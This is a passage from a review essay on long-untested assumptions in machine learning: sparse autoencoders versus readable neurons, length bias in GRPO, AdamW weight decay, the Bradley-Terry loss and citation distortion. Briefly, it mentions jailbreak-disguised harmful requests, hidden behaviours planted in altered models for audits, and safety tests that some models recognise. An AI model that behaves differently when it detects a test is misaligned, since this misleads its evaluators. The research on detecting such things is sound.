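The network then subtracts 0.31 from every reading and sets negative results to zero. This correctly leaves only A when A is present alone, but it wrongly leaves only B when A and C are both present. If each feature is absent 90% of the time, though, two or more occur together only about 8% of the time, so the network loses little. Each of the two numbers now represents part of nearly every feature, so neither means much on its own.

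A space with n dimensions has only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with n. Large networks therefore have far more of these nearly perpendicular directions available than small ones. Elhage and colleagues suggested that real networks might use them, but also wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Four years later, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

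### Sparse autoencoders

If a feature is a direction spread over many neurons, researchers need a way to find the direction. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which describes such a search inside the chatbot Claude 3 Sonnet, credits the toy models with triggering the main attempt. Its tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the activations of the first:

1. The autoencoder takes in the activations x of one layer, usually a few thousand numbers.
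2. It converts them into a much longer list of numbers f, called latents, nearly all of which are zero for any given word.
3. It adds up one fixed vector for each active latent, multiplied by that latent's value, to get a reconstruction x̂.

A common version trains the autoencoder to minimise

|x − x̂|² + λ Σ f_i

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction and the second penalises active latents, with λ setting the balance between them. Researchers hope that each latent will then represent one feature. But the formula only measures how well the activations can be rebuilt from few parts, not whether the original network uses the same parts.

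Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) popularized the method by applying it to a small one-layer language model. According to Cammarata, the median neuron in that model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. Anthropic said that the next main obstacle to interpreting large models was "engineering rather than science".

Training autoencoders for a large model is expensive, but researchers can download trained ones from public collections such as Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. They can also browse latents with automatically written descriptions on the website Neuronpedia. Between October 2023 and December 2024, researchers published at least eight versions of the autoencoder.

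Researchers mostly judged sparse autoencoders by how accurately they rebuilt the activations, because nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare with the autoencoders' latents. As late as March 2026, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues wrote in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* that earlier work suggested autoencoders separate concepts better than neurons do, but that no quantitative comparison had examined this.

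### The tests of 2025

The claim that neurons are mixed could be true even if the claim that autoencoders are useful is false, and vice versa. A network could have mixed neurons that autoencoders fail to separate, or readable neurons that autoencoders usefully group together. Researchers tested whether autoencoders are useful before they tested whether neurons are mixed.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested autoencoders on probing, which means training a simple classifier to detect a concept from a model's activations. It used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or happy tweets. Five standard methods, including logistic regression, used the activations of Google's Gemma 2 9B directly. The autoencoder method instead applied logistic regression to a small set of latents, usually the 16 or 128 that differed most between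 positive and negative examples.

To avoid choosing methods based on their test results, the researchers selected the method with the best validation score for each task, then checked whether adding autoencoders to the options improved test scores. With plenty of data, this procedure selected an autoencoder for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. The researchers had expected autoencoders to help when training examples were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled, but they found no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions.

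Autoencoders were also often less robust to changes in the data. One latent responded to the phrase "living room". On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.99 at detecting the phrase in English sentences but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the sentences into French.

An earlier Anthropic report had found a slight advantage for autoencoders on a single dataset, using latents from every word of a text instead of only the last. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of tasks on which autoencoders won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could use every word too. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, an informal account of the project, says that promising results repeatedly disappeared when the team looked hard for a strong baseline (a simpler method to compare against).

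*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested the scores that researchers use to judge latents. In the usual procedure, a language model reads passages in which a latent is active and writes a description of it. A language model then uses the description to judge whether the latent is active on the words marked in other passages. A high score suggests that the latent has a clear meaning.

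Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose parameters they had replaced with random numbers. In many settings, latents from the random copies scored about as well as those from the trained models, even though the copies had learned nothing. The test does not give everything a high score, since scores fell almost to chance when the researchers gave each word a fresh random vector every time it appeared.

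Even a random network treats the same word the same way each time, so a latent can respond to that word and be easy to describe. Latents from random networks mostly responded to one word or a few, whereas those from the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range. Autoencoders therefore do detect something learned in training, but the standard score barely reflects it. *Towards Monosemanticity* had made a similar comparison on its one-layer model, where the score did separate trained from random. As with normality in astronomy, the check was sound where researchers first made it, but its result did not hold in every later use.

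Google DeepMind's interpretability team had invested heavily in autoencoders and released Gemma Scope. In 2025, the team's Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported a test on a practical safety task, which was to detect harmful requests even when the user disguises them with a jailbreak. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others from different collections that used different jailbreaks.

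An ordinary linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations, was nearly perfect even on the new prompts. A probe that used one latent could not fit the training examples. A probe that used about 20 latents could fit them, but it did distinctly worse on the new prompts. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse on the autoencoders' reconstructions than on the original activations, so the autoencoders were apparently discarding information about harmful intent.

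The team stopped prioritising basic research on autoencoders. Smith and colleagues say this result alone would not have been enough, but other groups had found similar failures when trying to steer models and remove dangerous knowledge from them. They argue that if autoencoders were a large advance, it should be easier to find realistic tasks on which autoencoders beat simpler methods. They suspect the field has invested too much in autoencoders, but still expect them to be useful for investigating puzzling behaviour.

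Defenders can fairly reply that probing is a poor test of a tool for discovery. A probe needs labelled examples, so its designer must already know what to look for. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that probing is only a proxy for usefulness, and one of their examples supports the defenders. Using a latent, they found that many sentences in a well-known grammar dataset were mislabelled. Logistic regression could find the same errors, but they learned this only after finding the errors with the autoencoder.

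None of these failures shows that single neurons are readable. A successful linear probe usually combines many neurons, as one would expect if features were directions that don't line up with single neurons.

### The return to neurons

In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with neurons as with autoencoder latents. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects.

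Cammarata, who had helped establish the older view and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, made a broader argument in an October essay. Neurons in current language models can have positive or negative activations, and the essay treats these two "poles" separately. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, researchers on a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI counted only about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by their most generous measure.

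The models, tools and definitions all changed between these estimates, so the rise from 1.7% to 90% doesn't measure any one thing. Cammarata says the new figure depends on how weak an activation one counts and what one considers a single job. Counting poles separately also raises the figure, because a neuron with one meaning when positive and an unrelated meaning when negative counts as two clean poles, although many researchers would call it mixed. Even so, if each pole had one job, a layer would have only about two features per neuron, far fewer than the superposition hypothesis predicts.

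The essay explains most of the apparent mixing as "recursive generalization", in which a neuron first detects one pattern and then comes to detect related ones. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron could easily think that these patterns were unrelated.

Cammarata also re-examined InceptionV1, the image network used in much of the early work. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after changes to the architecture that kept the network's size and training data the same. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly readable. The smaller ones had neurons for broader categories, such as cars in general, instead of neurons that combined cars with something unrelated. This is good evidence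 against superposition as the explanation for InceptionV1's hard-to-interpret neurons, but language models may differ.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is a later technical study of another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This mixture-of-experts model sends each word or piece of a word to a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%, so most of a neuron's influence comes from its strongest activations.

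AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron they studied. Using these descriptions, a language model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage. This test was fairly easy because it compared the passages with random text. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The researchers accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

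In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what a neuron contributes, whereas much previous work studied what activates it. They did this work in Anthropic's fellowship programme. A neuron multiplies its activation by one fixed vector and adds the result to the residual stream, a running list of numbers that all the layers share. To interpret these vectors, they used the J-lens, which uses a vector's average effect on later computation to estimate the concepts it represents.

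One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when the text concerns John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and when it concerns the Gospel writer John. The neuron is mixed if judged by what activates it, but it contributes the same thing in both cases. When Shone and Dunlap judged neurons by what they contribute, they found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

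When researchers switched neurons off, they usually had to change many of them to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact. A fact can therefore be spread over many neurons and still be readable.

The 1% figure depends on how well the J-lens works. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions in the text add a lot of noise to the lens's averages, and offer an improved version. The figure also counts only concepts that a neuron contributes at the same moment, so it can't be compared directly with Cammarata's 90%.

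### Replies to the new results

Someone who holds the older view can accept much of this and still believe in superposition. A single layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons, each of which adds its own vector to a residual stream of 4,096 numbers. These vectors cannot all be at right angles to one another, so the residual stream may well hold more features than it has dimensions, even if each neuron represents only one feature. Many autoencoders are trained on the residual stream, and they could still be needed there. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also notes that many learned features are substantially less mixed than individual neurons.

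Another objection concerns the number of neurons involved. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep for each word or piece of a word to stop its loss rising by more than 2.9%. Across 23 open models, the share needed generally fell as models grew, but the number rose. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 neurons and the largest about 286,000. This doesn't contradict the claim that each neuron has one job, but a person could not follow a computation with 286,000 parts, even if each part were readable.

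The same study found that, in two mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how the models sort words among their experts. The study did not yet include this check for the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the sorting depends less on the word itself.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks whether results from ordinary text would hold in the unexpected situations that safety researchers care about most. This is the i.i.d. assumption again. A description that predicts a neuron's behaviour on web pages may fail on a jailbreak, much as the "living room" latent failed on French.

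### What would decide the matter

The researchers who ran the 23-model study have announced a labelling test of Cammarata's 90% figure. To be convincing, the test would need rules, fixed in advance, for what counts as one job and how weak an activation to include. Raters could then judge neurons, autoencoder latents and random directions from the same model without knowing which was which. If neurons did no better than random directions, the old assumption would stand. If they did as well as the latents, the main reason for training autoencoders on those layers would be gone. Heap and colleagues' result is a good reason to include a randomly initialised copy of the model too. The test should also use some unusual passages.

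Comparing language models of different sizes could test what causes any remaining mixing of concepts within single neurons. If superposition is responsible, neurons in smaller models should combine more unrelated concepts. If Cammarata is right, they should cover broader but still coherent concepts, as in the image networks.

Neither result would settle whether autoencoders are useful, and it is also an open question whether readable neurons are. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, a weakness autoencoders share on that task. But neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in altered models.

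Neurons also need no extra training, and in November 2026 Neuronpedia added 8.6 million of them from nine models to its site. Autoencoders therefore have a stronger baseline to beat. The fairest comparison would be an audit in which nobody knows beforehand what is wrong with the model, so there are no labelled examples for training a probe. Autoencoders would be worth the extra training if auditors who used them found problems that auditors reading neurons missed.

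## Assumptions carried by shared code

Most researchers download a training program instead of writing one from scratch, and change only the part they are studying. Small choices in the rest of the code, such as a single division in language model training, can therefore enter many papers without anyone arguing for them.

### Dividing by the length of an answer

Developers often train a language model on mathematics problems by letting it answer each question several times and rewarding the correct answers. A program can check the answers, so the method needs no reward model. A popular algorithm for this is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024:

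1. The model writes a group of answers to one question. Each answer scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
2. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. In GRPO the result is called the advantage, and it is positive for right answers and negative for wrong ones.
3. Every token (a word or piece of a word) receives the advantage of its answer. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely.
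4. The algorithm averages over the tokens in each answer, and then over the answers.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, showed that the averaging in the last step biases what the model learns. If we leave out a rule that limits the size of each update, the weight of one token is

weight = advantage of the answer / (number of answers × length of the answer)

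Suppose two wrong answers to a question each have an advantage of −1, but one has 100 tokens and the other has 1,000. Dividing each advantage by the answer's length gives −0.01 per token for the short answer and −0.001 for the long one, before dividing by the number of answers. Training penalises the short answer ten times as much per token, so it favours longer answers among wrong ones and shorter answers among right ones.

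DeepSeek reported that its R1-Zero model's answers grew steadily longer during training, and many people took this as a sign that the model was learning to reason and check its own work. Liu and colleagues argue that the division may have caused some of the growth.

The division by length predates GRPO. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the 2017 algorithm that GRPO builds on, adds up the tokens' contributions without dividing by length. But Liu and colleagues examined five popular open-source programs that apply PPO to language models (TRL, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero) and found that all five divided by length. Two of these came from projects that had reproduced the growth in answer length. Anyone who checked only the PPO formula would have concluded that the bias could not affect those projects.

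Liu and colleagues speculate, plausibly, that the habit of averaging over tokens came from pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. Programmers pack that text into blocks of equal length, so averaging divides every block's total by the same number and makes the calculation more stable. Answers to questions vary in length, so the same line of code gives tokens in different answers different weights.

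Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO done right"), a corrected version of GRPO, divides each answer's summed loss by a constant, such as the maximum length allowed, instead of by the answer's own length. It also drops the division by the standard deviation of the rewards, which gave extra weight to questions that were very easy or very hard. For example, with 16 answers per question, a question with one right answer got about twice the multiplier of a question with eight.

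"Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training" reports training a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with both GRPO and Dr. GRPO. Answers grew longer with both at first, as the model improved. With GRPO they kept growing after the improvement had slowed, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth. Dr. GRPO also made wrong answers on the test questions substantially shorter without reducing accuracy. Because Dr. GRPO removes both the division by answer length and the division by the standard deviation of rewards, the comparison does not establish how much of the effect came from length alone. Since answers also grew with Dr. GRPO, the length bias explains at most part of the growth in R1-Zero's answers.

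Later evidence on how much the bias matters is mixed. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that wrong answers ran much longer than right ones in another small model trained with GRPO's averaging. In *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026), which trains a model to find many objects in one image, short outputs were more likely to score well early in training, so the division pushed the model towards reporting fewer objects.

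But *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) used the corrected loss to repeat its comparison of training on right and wrong answers, and found the same trends. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the bias has little effect in GRPO, because right and wrong answers roughly balance in each step, but matters more in the related algorithm GSPO.

### The argument after the correction

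Dr. GRPO's correction makes updates noisier because it removes the division by answer length. In *VL Norm*, He, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out that long answers give noisier information about how to adjust the model, and that dividing by length reduces this noise. For a group with one answer of 100 tokens and one of 1,000, their formulas imply that the noise relative to the size of the update is about 1.7 times as large with Dr. GRPO as with GRPO.

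Their alternative divides by length, then rescales the weights so that they add up to the same constant in every group. Adding this rule to an existing algorithm, DAPO, reduced the training steps needed to reach the same accuracy on a number puzzle from 1,000 to 375.

He et al. call their rule unbiased, but the proof assumes that answers of every length give the same update on average. This is doubtful if wrong answers tend to be longer than right ones. In the version with the least noise, each token of the 100-token wrong answer still gets ten times the weight of each token of the 1,000-token one, as in GRPO. Rescaling the whole group doesn't change that ratio. A setting moves the rule towards Dr. GRPO but adds noise.

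DAPO itself averages over all the tokens in a group at once. Every token counts equally, so if the wrong answers are ten times as long as the right ones, they have ten times as much total weight. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, regard this as a bias too. The PPO formula also counts every token equally, so by that standard it is not an error, but it can make training less stable. Their rule averages over tokens separately for right and wrong answers, then weights the two averages by the number of answers in each set.

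They trained two models on two sets of mathematics problems. The table gives accuracy at the end of training, averaged over six benchmarks.

| Model and training problems | Average within each answer first | Average over all tokens | Balanced rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 34.5% | 33.6% | 34.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 44.8% | 43.6% | 47.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 31.7% | 32.9% | 33.2% |
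| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 46.1% | 43.5% | 46.4% |

The original averaging finished ahead of token averaging in three of the four cases, although token averaging reached a higher peak in three of the four. Most of these gaps are small given how much the training runs fluctuate, so they are not strong evidence that the original averaging seriously harmed accuracy.

Some teams that train AI agents have returned to something close to the earlier method, because agents' records of their work vary greatly in length. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) reports that token averaging can destabilise training when many long failures occur together, and prefers to average within each complete run first. *EviRover* (2026) also argues for giving each run equal weight. Unlike in 2024, developers now give reasons for the choice.

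Libraries have also changed, but in different ways. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* explains that its version of GRPO leaves out the division by length, and cites Liu and colleagues as the reason. verl's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* page lists three settings that a user must change to get Dr. GRPO. According to Huang and colleagues, verl averages over all tokens by default. EasyDeL also uses the DAPO version by default. swift's *Loss Types* page still describes the original division as standard. Two researchers who both report using GRPO may therefore have run different calculations.

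The correction also appears in textbooks and surveys. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey with later additions, lists seven other methods that omit the division, and *What Broke & Why* (2026) presents Dr. GRPO as a standard fix.

### Weight decay in the Adam optimiser

An older error in shared code lasted longer. Weight decay, which dates from the 1980s, shrinks every parameter of a network slightly at each training step, which helps to prevent overfitting. L2 regularisation instead adds a penalty to the loss that grows with the square of each parameter. In stochastic gradient descent, the simplest common training method, the two do the same thing. Let w be a parameter, g the slope of the loss, α the learning rate and λ the strength of the penalty. One step with L2 regularisation is

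new w = w − α(g + λw) = (1 − αλ)w − αg

In plain stochastic gradient descent with learning rate α, adding an L2 penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss is equivalent to ordinary weight decay, because the penalty shrinks the weights by a fraction αλ at each step. Library programmers implemented the L2 penalty and often called it weight decay, which was reasonable as long as people trained networks this way.

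Adam, an optimiser published in 2014, divides each parameter's slope by a running measure s of how large its slopes have recently been. With L2 regularisation, it divides the penalty too:

new w = w − α(g + λw) / s

Suppose two parameters have the same value, but s is 10 for one and 0.1 for the other. The penalty shrinks the second a hundred times as much as the first, whereas true weight decay would shrink both equally.

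In *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) separated the two operations in a version of Adam called AdamW. On two image-recognition data sets, its test error was about 15% lower than Adam's. In one experiment, Adam's best results with an L2 penalty were no better than its results without one. Another group, which classified brain signals, sent them a comparison with identical settings, in which switching to AdamW raised accuracy from 61% to 72% for one network and from 71% to 74% for another.

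Researchers had already noticed that networks trained with Adam often did worse on new data than networks trained with gradient descent. They had tried to explain this by how adaptive optimisers work and the shape of the solutions they find. Loshchilov and Hutter concluded that a major cause was the ineffective penalty. Researchers had partly mistaken an error in the libraries for a property of the algorithm, much as others had mistaken longer answers for more reasoning.

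No one separated weight decay from the L2 penalty in print until almost three years after Adam was published. Volunteers then quickly wrote versions of AdamW for PyTorch, TensorFlow, Keras and Caffe, and OpenAI used it in 2018 to train its first GPT model. PyTorch added AdamW to its own library in August 2019, 21 months after the AdamW paper appeared. It left the existing Adam unchanged, so old programs kept the L2 penalty unless someone edited them.

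Later versions kept only part of the correction. Loshchilov and Hutter wanted researchers to be able to adjust the decay and the learning rate independently, so their formula does not multiply the decay by the learning rate. PyTorch's version does, and so does the formula in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which gives 0.1 as a typical decay strength. At a learning rate of 0.001, that shrinks each parameter by 0.01% per step. In the original formula, 0.1 would shrink it by 10% per step, so anyone who copies the number without the formula can be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

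Researchers are still revising the rule. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) describes a recent variant, AdamC, that also adjusts the decay strength as the learning rate changes, and reports that it makes training more stable.

### The standard loss for comparisons

The Bradley-Terry loss also spread through shared code, although it is a deliberate modelling choice and the code computes it correctly. OpenAI's lm-human-preferences, released in 2019, was the company's first public program for training language models on human preferences. Raters picked the best of four answers, and the program applied Luce's rule to all four scores. Most later projects compared two answers at a time, which reduces the loss to one line of code, the negative log-sigmoid of the difference between the two scores.

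The Bradley-Terry loss is the standard loss in TRL's and OpenRLHF's programs for training reward models. TRL's default loss for direct preference optimisation, a method whose derivation relies on the Bradley-Terry model, applies the same function to the chatbot's own probabilities. A user who runs any of these programs with the default settings adopts the Bradley-Terry model without having to choose it.

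The 2017 version by Christiano and colleagues allowed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, but the one-line loss omits this. Suppose a careless rater prefers an answer that the reward model scores 5 points lower than the other. The one-line loss then pushes the scores towards the mistake about nine times as hard as the 2017 version would. If the gap is only 1 point, it pushes about 20% harder. The omission therefore matters mainly when the rater is wrong and the reward model scores the better answer much higher.

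A programmer could restore the allowance in a few minutes, but the data format is harder to change. Public data sets of comparisons, including the one Anthropic released, typically store two texts for each comparison, labelled "chosen" and "rejected", and the libraries are written for this format. It has no field for the rater's identity, a tie or the strength of the preference. A researcher who wanted to test whether one score per answer can represent a divided group of raters would therefore need to collect new data.

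### Simulated raters

Shared benchmarks can protect an assumption from being contradicted. Human raters are slow and expensive, so researchers often test preference-learning methods on simulated raters. A program scores two clips from a task with a known reward, then uses a formula to pick a winner. Researchers can generate thousands of comparisons this way in seconds, and they can use the known reward to measure how well the trained agent does.

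*B-Pref*, the 2021 benchmark, made such tests easier to compare by offering several kinds of simulated rater. Some make random mistakes, skip pairs in which neither clip is good, or call close pairs equal. One gives more weight to the later steps of a clip. But they all score a clip by adding up its rewards, with or without weights, so none accounts for where the agent could go next.

In the delivery van example, a simulated rater that follows partial return is as likely to prefer the clip in which the van drives away from its goal as the one in which it drives towards it. An algorithm that assumes partial return predicts these even odds and has a loss of 0.69, the lowest possible for a coin toss. An algorithm that assumes regret assigns a 98% probability to the rater choosing the drive towards the goal, and its loss is 2.02. The benchmark would rank the regret model far behind, even though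 that model better fitted the preferences of real people in the delivery game.

When researchers replace human raters with a large reward model, the model gives every answer one score, so its preferences can't form a cycle in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. A method that assumes one score per answer will look adequate on such data, and a method that can represent cycles will seem to add nothing.

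Tests of this kind are still useful for checking whether an algorithm learns quickly when its assumptions hold, and *B-Pref*'s error-prone raters can show whether it tolerates mistakes. If the data come from a different formula than the one the algorithm assumes, as in the simulations by Knox and colleagues, the tests can also show how much harm the mismatch does. They cannot show which formula describes people, because no person has contributed any data.

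### How much code researchers share and reuse

Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, examined about 55,000 papers accepted at five leading machine learning and computer vision conferences between 2021 and 2025. They used a language model to find each paper's code and record what it contained and whether it acknowledged earlier repositories. The most acknowledged 20% of repositories received 81.5% of all acknowledgements. An error in one of these repositories could spread to many projects, although an acknowledgement doesn't show which parts a project copied.

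Papers with public code had more than twice as many citations on average as papers without it, though Hicsonmez and colleagues stress that this is a correlation. Code may attract citations by making a method easier to reuse, but well-known groups may also be more likely to publish code, and sharing it may be more common in some popular topics. If reuse explains even part of the difference, researchers have an incentive to release code, and methods that come with code will spread faster whether or not their assumptions are better.

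In 2025 the share of papers with public code fell at four of the five conferences and rose slightly at ICML. At CVPR, a computer vision conference, it fell from about 46% to 44%. These figures are approximate because the researchers adjusted their instructions to the language model until its answers matched their own on a sample of 100 papers, and they had no separate sample for checking the result.

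Less sharing would slow the spread of errors but also make them harder to find. Liu and colleagues could find the division by length in other people's PPO code only because that code was public.

Programmers write down some of their assumptions in code comments. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Claimed Assumptions in Deep Learning Frameworks*, searched the comments in nine frameworks, including TensorFlow and PyTorch, for words such as "assume" and "assumption". They found 3,084 stated assumptions, 1,460 of them in TensorFlow. Most concern technical details, such as the shape of an array or the order in which functions run. Some were wrong. For example, one assumption in TensorFlow's code for distributing work among devices was that any array of data could be copied from one device to another. This wasn't always true, and users who didn't know that ran into failures. One report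 of the problem took more than nine months to close and involved 17 people.

Of the 3,084 statements, 806 repeated another statement exactly, but only 22 appeared in two frameworks and none in three. This suggests that programmers often copy stated assumptions within a framework but rarely from one framework to another. However, the count misses copies with even slightly different wording. Yang and colleagues cite two TensorFlow comments that differ only in saying "both operands" and "the two operands".

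The search would also have missed any assumption that nobody had noticed and written down. A programmer who doesn't realise that averaging over tokens changes the algorithm has no reason to write a comment about it.

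## What the cases share, and why untested assumptions last

Researchers used each of the seven assumptions for between one and forty years before anyone tested it. In the table, "first use" means the first prominent machine learning work that relied on the assumption, and "first test" means the first study that checked it against data, people or a trained system.

| Assumption | Origin | First use | First test | Years between | Harm found |
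|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People choose in proportion to exponentiated reward | Psychology, 1957–59 | 2007 | 2020 | 13 | No verdict: wrong about some choices, unclear effect on learned rewards |
| People add up a clip's rewards | RLHF, 2017 | 2017 | 2022 | 5 | Serious when the data lacked early endings, limited otherwise |
| One score explains every comparison | Chess ratings, 1928 | 2017 | 2026 | 9 | Limited for chatbot rankings, no verdict for reward models |
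| Data are i.i.d. | Statistics, nineteenth century | 1971 | 2011 | 40 | Serious for accuracy in use, limited for rankings |
| Values stay fixed | Economics, nineteenth century | 2016 | 2024 | 8 | No verdict: the users were simulated |
| Single neurons cannot be read | Interpretability research, about 2022 | 2022 | 2023 | 1 | No verdict: early counts supported it, later ones did not |
| Dividing by answer length is neutral | Probably pretraining code | 2024 | 2025 | 1 | Limited: longer wrong answers, little effect on accuracy |

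Some of these dates are matters of judgement. Counting Siththaranjan and colleagues' 2023 search for hidden disagreement as the first test of the assumption of one score would cut that gap from nine years to six. The table also leaves out assumptions that nobody has tested yet, so the median gap of eight years probably understates how long untested assumptions last. Because the table over-represents assumptions that attracted critics, it can't show what share of all modelling assumptions do harm.

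The gaps partly reflect how hard the tests were. Liu and colleagues could find the division by answer length by reading public code, whereas Knox and colleagues had to design a game and teach people its rules before they could test partial return. But difficulty doesn't fully explain the gaps. Debreu's objection practically describes an experiment, and when Bobu and colleagues finally ran one, they needed only 80 people recruited online.

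An early test is no guarantee either. Researchers checked whether neurons were readable within about a year, and the answer is still disputed.

In several of the cases, the false assumption distorted the size of a difference but not which option came out ahead. Correcting the Arena's scores barely changed the chatbots' ranking, and the rebuilt ImageNet test lowered every program's accuracy while leaving the ranking almost unchanged. An algorithm that wrongly assumes partial return can still learn the best behaviour. Machine learning researchers mostly want to know which of two methods is better, and an error that preserves the order doesn't show up in that comparison, which probably helps such assumptions last. This also suggests that trouble is more likely where the size of a number matters, or where the error affects some competitors more than others, as in safety tests that some models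 recognise more easily.

### Warnings that did not travel

Four of the assumptions came from older fields, where critics had already found their weak points. Machine learning researchers adopted the formulas, mostly without the critics' warnings. Debreu published his objection to Luce's rule 47 years before Ramachandran and Amir used the exponential version to infer rewards. Psychologists had evidence from 1963 onwards against the assumption that each option has a single score. Koopmans questioned the assumption of an unchanging source in 1937, and Marshall had limited the assumption of fixed tastes to short periods.

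Ignorance was probably only part of the reason these assumptions lasted. Anyone who needs a formula can use it without recognising that the warnings about it apply to their own problem. The known fixes were also hard to transfer to machine learning. For example, economists' methods for grouping similar options start from a list of options, and nobody can list all of a robot's possible movements.

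The assumptions about clips, neurons and answer length arose within machine learning, and their critics mostly did not build on earlier work. Reading more economics would not have revealed the division by answer length.

### How repetition replaces testing

The most detailed evidence on how a scientific community comes to accept an untested claim is from medicine. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, studied a belief about inclusion body myositis, a muscle-wasting disease. The belief was that patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein injures the fibres. Greenberg collected every English-language paper on PubMed that addressed the claim up to October 2007, and found 242 papers with 675 citations supporting their statements about it.

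Only ten of the papers contained experimental data on whether the claim was true. Four supported it, but all four came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. The other six weakened or contradicted it. In three of those six, independent laboratories had examined 35 patients. A typical sample contains thousands of fibres, but the laboratories found no affected fibres in 28 of the patients and five or fewer in each of the other seven.

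Greenberg describes three ways in which later papers distorted this record:

- **Bias.** The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to the experimental papers, and the six critical ones received 6%. The laboratory behind the four supportive papers had also written two of the critical ones. It never cited one of those two again, although it cited other experiments on the subject 104 times.
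- **Amplification.** Papers without any data of their own passed the claim on. Between 1996 and 2007, the number of supportive citations grew sevenfold, to 636, while the number of critical ones reached only 21.
- **Invention.** Some papers changed what their sources had claimed. One idea, that the protein builds up before other damage appears, began as a hypothesis. Later papers stated it as fact and cited the papers that had only suggested it. Of 37 citations for this idea, nine led to papers that did not mention the order of events at all.

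Greenberg also counted chains of citations, in which one paper cites a second, which cites a third. There were 220,553 supportive chains and 28 critical ones. These figures exaggerate the imbalance, because a few citations can form many chains. If ten papers cite a review that cites four experiments, those 14 citations form 40 chains from the papers to the experiments. But 95% of the chains ran through four reviews by the same research group, which shows how much depended on a few authors.

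A small distortion could therefore spread widely. One experiment found no β amyloid in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two. Three papers cited it as confirming the claim, and ten years later those three citations were part of 7,848 chains.

The distortions also appeared in grant proposals. Greenberg obtained nine successful proposals that discussed the claim, and eight contained biased or invented citations. Some applicants used these citations to justify their proposed research.

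To see how much the bias mattered, Greenberg simulated a version of the network in which every paper supporting the claim also acknowledged the critical evidence available at the time. Five of the six neglected papers then counted as authorities, by a measure similar to those search engines use to rank web pages.

This can happen without anyone acting dishonestly. Greenberg suggests that many authors had never heard of the critical experiments, because no review mentioned them. Researchers who get negative results also have little to write about afterwards. Accepting the prevailing view makes it easier to publish and win grants, so a researcher may accept it even if her own evidence is against it. Economists call this an information cascade.

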